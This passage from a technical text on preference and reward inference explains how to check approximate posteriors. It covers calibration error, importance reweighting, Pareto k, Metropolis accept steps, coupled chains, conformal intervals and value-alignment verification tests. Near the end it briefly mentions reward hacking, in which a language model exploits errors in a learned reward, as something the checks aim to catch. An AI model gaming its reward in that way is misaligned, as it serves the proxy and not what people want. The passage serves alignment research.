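On a small problem, comparing the approximation with a reference posterior can reveal both a missing peak and a wrong width. The comparison needs measures besides coverage. In their August 2026 test, Bajgar and colleagues also measured the average log density that each posterior assigned to the true rewards, which is higher when a posterior is both accurate and suitably wide. ValueWalk scored −2.43, QVIRL −2.44 and AVRIL −7.57, so AVRIL gave the true rewards a density about 170 times lower than ValueWalk did.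 An approximation that works in 64 states can still fail in a million, but increasing the size of the test problem in steps can show whether the error is growing.

None of the simulated checks can reveal a wrong human model, because the assumed model generates the feedback. Only the choices of real people can contradict it. Researchers therefore hold back some human comparisons during training and check whether the predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. *RewardUQ* uses the expected calibration error, which sorts predictions into M groups:

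calibration error = sum over groups of (group's share of comparisons) × |observed frequency − average prediction|

The calibration measure counts every comparison in both directions, so that the order of the two responses doesn't matter. As a result, a model that predicts 50 percent for every pair has a calibration error of zero. Like the algorithm that returns the prior, this model is calibrated but uninformative, which accuracy or log-likelihood would reveal. *RewardUQ* tuned its methods on UltraFeedback, whose labels came from a language model, so the tuning stage measured agreement with that model's judgements rather than with people's.

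Testing predictions of held-out behaviour can also reveal problems in a method that performs well. In the Atari game Pong, Bajgar and colleagues' QVIRL and the point-estimate method IQ-Learn had almost the same returns, but their log-likelihoods for a simulated expert's held-out actions were −2.09 and −12.43 respectively. If these are averages per action, both did worse than assigning equal probability to Pong's six actions, which would score −1.79.

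A system can predict human choices perfectly without having learned what people want. In the earlier example about Linda, the reward model correctly predicts how often annotators prefer the biased answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but it has learned the wrong preference. Detecting this kind of error requires evidence that doesn't share the bias, such as people's judgements after someone has explained the mistake to them.

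Comparing the two kinds of test helps locate a problem. If an algorithm fails on simulated principals, its computation is at fault. If it passes that test but predicts real choices badly, the human model or the prior is a more likely cause, provided the simulated task resembles the real one.

### Reweighting the draws

The importance ratios can also correct the posterior. Instead of a plain average over draws from q, the algorithm computes

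corrected average of h = sum of w(r) × h(r) / sum of w(r)

where h is whatever quantity it wants to know. This requires one evaluation of the likelihood and prior for each draw. As with a particle filter, the effective sample size comes from each draw's share of the total weight.

In the table's first example, q is the Laplace approximation after one comparison, with a prior standard deviation of 3. In the second, the exact posterior is a Gaussian with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, but q is centred at 0 with the same standard deviation, as if the algorithm had hardly learned from the feedback. For each q, the five draws are its 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles.

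| Percentile of q | Laplace draw | Share of weight | Shifted draw | Share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | −0.72 | 13% | −0.64 | 0.003% |
| 30th | 0.54 | 19% | −0.26 | 0.07% |
| 50th | 1.42 | 20% | 0 | 0.6% |
| 70th | 2.30 | 21% | 0.26 | 4.6% |
| 90th | 3.56 | 27% | 0.64 | 94.8% |

In the Laplace case, reweighting the five draws raises the average preference from 1.42 to 1.74. This is still below the exact answer of 2.27 because none of the draws comes from the long upper tail. More draws would move the estimate towards the exact answer. The effective sample size of 4.7 out of 5 wrongly makes the correction look almost complete.

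In the shifted case, one draw gets nearly all the weight, and the effective sample size falls to 1.1. The corrected average is 0.62 instead of 2, because reweighting only changes how much each existing draw counts, and none of the draws is near 2. Roughly nine million draws from this q would be needed to match one draw from the exact posterior.

For a single comparison, Pareto k has a simple formula. The likelihood is nearly flat for strong preferences, so the posterior's upper tail has the same shape as the prior's. This gives

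k = 1 − (variance of q) / (variance of the prior)

| Prior standard deviation | k for Laplace | k for expectation propagation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

Reweighting can therefore correct the Laplace approximation when the prior is narrow, but it barely works when the prior's standard deviation is 3 and fails when it is 10. For expectation propagation, k never exceeds 2/π (about 0.64), however wide the prior is. Halving an ordinary sampling error takes four times as many draws, but with plain reweighting it takes about nine times as many at k = 0.69 and about a hundred times as many at k = 0.85.

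Pareto smoothing makes the correction more stable. Vehtari and colleagues replace the largest ratios, about 190 in a sample of 4,000, with evenly spaced values from the fitted curve, so a single extreme draw has less influence. *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022) warns that no such change can make up for a q that is too far from the posterior.

That paper is about differential equations, but its method would suit preference inference. The method runs a Markov chain with a fast, inaccurate equation solver, then reweights the draws with an accurate one. A robot could similarly sample reward functions with a planner that stops early and run a full planner only on the final draws. If full planning took ten hours, as in the Atari example, correcting 500 draws would take 5,000 hours on one machine, or ten hours on 500.

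Reweighting becomes harder as the number of unknowns grows. If q has 90 percent of the right standard deviation for one unknown, the effective sample size falls by only 3 percent. With 200 independent unknowns, each with the same error, it falls by a factor of about 290, so 4,000 draws give an effective sample size of about 14. The method also needs a correct likelihood, so it can't fix errors caused by a poor estimate of the normalising term.

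### Accept steps and coupled chains

A Metropolis accept step uses the same ratios but makes the draws into a Markov chain. The algorithm proposes a fresh draw r′ from q and moves there from r with probability

min(1, w(r′) / w(r))

In the Laplace example, the chain always accepts a move from the middle draw to the highest one but accepts a move to the lowest only 63 percent of the time. In the shifted example, a chain at the highest draw accepts a move to the next one only 5 percent of the time, so it gets stuck in the same case where reweighting would fail. The chain's long-run distribution is exact if q covers every possible reward function, but the chain may take too long to reach it to be useful.

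An accept step also removes the excess width from Langevin sampling. The price is a calculation with all the feedback at every step, which is what stochastic-gradient versions were meant to avoid. When the exact likelihood is slow, an algorithm can screen proposals with a cheap version first. It applies the ordinary accept rule with the cheap posterior, then accepts each survivor with probability

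min(1, exact posterior ratio / cheap posterior ratio)

The chain still targets the exact posterior. If one proposal in ten passes the screening, the algorithm computes the exact likelihood only a tenth as often. Double Metropolis–Hastings is a related correction for feedback whose likelihood has an unknown normalising term.

Both methods still leave the bias from a chain's starting point. Coupled chains can remove it without an infinitely long run. The algorithm runs two chains, X and Y, with the same rules and the same distribution of starting points. It keeps Y one step behind X and links their random choices so that they eventually meet and stay together. If they first meet at step τ, the estimate of the average of h is

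h(X₀) + sum over t from 1 to τ − 1 of [h(Xₜ) − h(Yₜ₋₁)]

Suppose X takes the values 0, 3, 2 and Y takes the values 1, 2, so the chains meet when both reach 2. The estimate is 0 + (3 − 1) = 2. It is correct on average because Yₜ₋₁ has the same distribution as Xₜ₋₁, so on average each bracket adds the change in X from one step to the next. These changes add up to the difference between the starting value and the long-run average.

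Each pair takes at least twice the work of one chain, but thousands of pairs can run in parallel, and averaging them reduces the error without leaving a bias. A single pair can give an impossible estimate, such as a probability above 1. Separate peaks remain a problem because, if both chains start near the bakery, they usually meet there at once, and all the evidence for the bookshop comes from rare pairs with huge corrections. If one pair in ten thousand has such a correction, a run of a thousand pairs contains none about 90 percent of the time. Coupling also can't correct a faulty planner, because both chains use it.

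### Widening intervals to fit past errors

Conformal calibration accepts the approximation as it is and adjusts its intervals. For each of n test cases with a known answer, the designer computes a score:

score = |true value − estimated mean| / estimated standard deviation

For 90 percent intervals with 99 test cases, the designer finds the 90th smallest score and extends each new interval that many estimated standard deviations on each side of the estimated mean. A new interval then contains the truth with at least 90 percent probability, even if the posterior is inaccurate, provided the new case comes from the same source as the test cases. If an algorithm returns the right mean but half the right standard deviation, its nominal 90 percent intervals contain the truth only 59 percent of the time. Calibration raises the multiplier from 1.64 to about 3.3, which restores the correct coverage.

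Nobody can observe a real person's reward function, so inferred preferences can't be checked against it directly. The designer can use simulated principals, whose rewards are known, but this corrects only approximation error. With real people, the designer can calibrate predictions of observable responses, such as ratings or choices.

The guarantee also holds only on average. For the amortised network that gave every user the same standard deviation, calibration would bring overall coverage to 90 percent, but coverage would be 99.6 percent for users with nine pieces of feedback and 80 percent for those with one. Calibrating each group separately would fix this if each group had enough test cases. Wider intervals still wouldn't correct a biased mean or restore an explanation that the algorithm has dropped.

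### Questions that separate plausible rewards

A system can also ask the principal questions to reduce its uncertainty. One common rule, which Zhou and Biyik describe, chooses the comparison for which the predicted answer varies most across sampled reward functions. To check for approximation error, it is better to choose a comparison on which different inference methods disagree. After the principal's first two train journeys, the exact posterior predicts a 63 percent chance that they will choose the quiet train over the fast one, while the prediction without the normalising terms is 50 percent. One answer can hardly distinguish these predictions, but with answers from about 50 principals who had made the same first two choices, the difference would be two standard errors. A question on which all the methods agree cannot show which is right, though a surprising answer could still reveal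 a fault they share.

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) reverse the roles by having the person test the robot. They call a robot ε-aligned if, from every starting state, its behaviour falls short of the best possible by at most ε under the person's reward function. One version of the test is for people who can't write that function down.

1. Ask the person to compare pairs of trajectories, and infer a posterior over reward weights.
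2. Use the posterior mean to estimate how much better the preferred trajectory is in each pair, and keep the pairs where the difference is at least ε.
3. Remove questions whose answers follow from the others.
4. Ask the robot the remaining questions. It passes if it agrees with the person on all of them.

In a simulated driving task with a simulated person, a six-question test, reduced from 100 comparisons, classified every robot correctly. A test built from real people's answers was 72 percent accurate, which is weak support for relying on such a test, though this was only a pilot study. The theory assumes that the robot acts rationally and that its reward is a weighted sum of features it shares with the person.

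Approximation error can enter this test at step 2. If ε is 2, the comparison in the Laplace example above stays in the test under the exact estimate but drops out under the Laplace estimate. The person can also make mistakes: if each of six answers has an 88 percent chance of being right, the answer key probably contains at least one mistake. Repeating the most important questions would make the test more reliable.

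### An order of checks

For a small reward problem, where a computer can evaluate the likelihood of any reward function, the following order finds the cheapest problems first.

1. Solve a tiny version exactly and compare. This catches coding errors such as a missing normalising term. Preference researchers already compare methods with reference posteriors.
2. Run simulation-based calibration with 100 simulated principals, then with 1,000 if nothing shows up. Rank the likelihood and the chosen-minus-rejected difference as well as individual rewards. Preference researchers have measured coverage in this kind of simulation, but the evidence for the rank histograms comes from problems such as regression and disease mapping.
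3. On the real feedback, run at least four chains from widely separated starting points and check R-hat and the effective sample size. These are routine wherever people use MCMC.
4. For a Gaussian or variational posterior, compute Pareto k. Reweight if it is below 0.7, and otherwise add an accept step or use MCMC. Pareto smoothing and coupled chains come from general statistics and have no established record in preference inference.
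5. Predict held-out human choices, then ask the principal about cases where the surviving reward functions disagree. Both are established in preference learning.

A large reward model needs a different order, because training it a thousand times on simulated feedback is out of the question.

1. Start with held-out human comparisons, which developers already use. Measure calibration separately for different kinds of text, and include responses that a language model produced while optimising the reward, since errors there do the most harm.
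2. Freeze the network and test only its linear head. Keep the real pairs of responses, draw the head's weights from the prior, simulate new Bradley–Terry labels and run simulation-based calibration. Each run is then an ordinary logistic regression. This is a proposal rather than established practice.
3. Compare the uncertainty method in use with a long MCMC run over the head's weights, which Bayesian REX has shown to be practical for a small head.
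4. Retrain the whole network a few times on labels from a "gold" reward model, as in the studies of reward hacking, and check whether the gold scores fall inside the predicted intervals.
5. Send the responses on which the models disagree most to people before acting on them. Choosing comparisons by disagreement is common in preference learning. Using conformal calibration to set the threshold for asking would be a further step, and it would need fresh human judgements whenever the language model's outputs changed.
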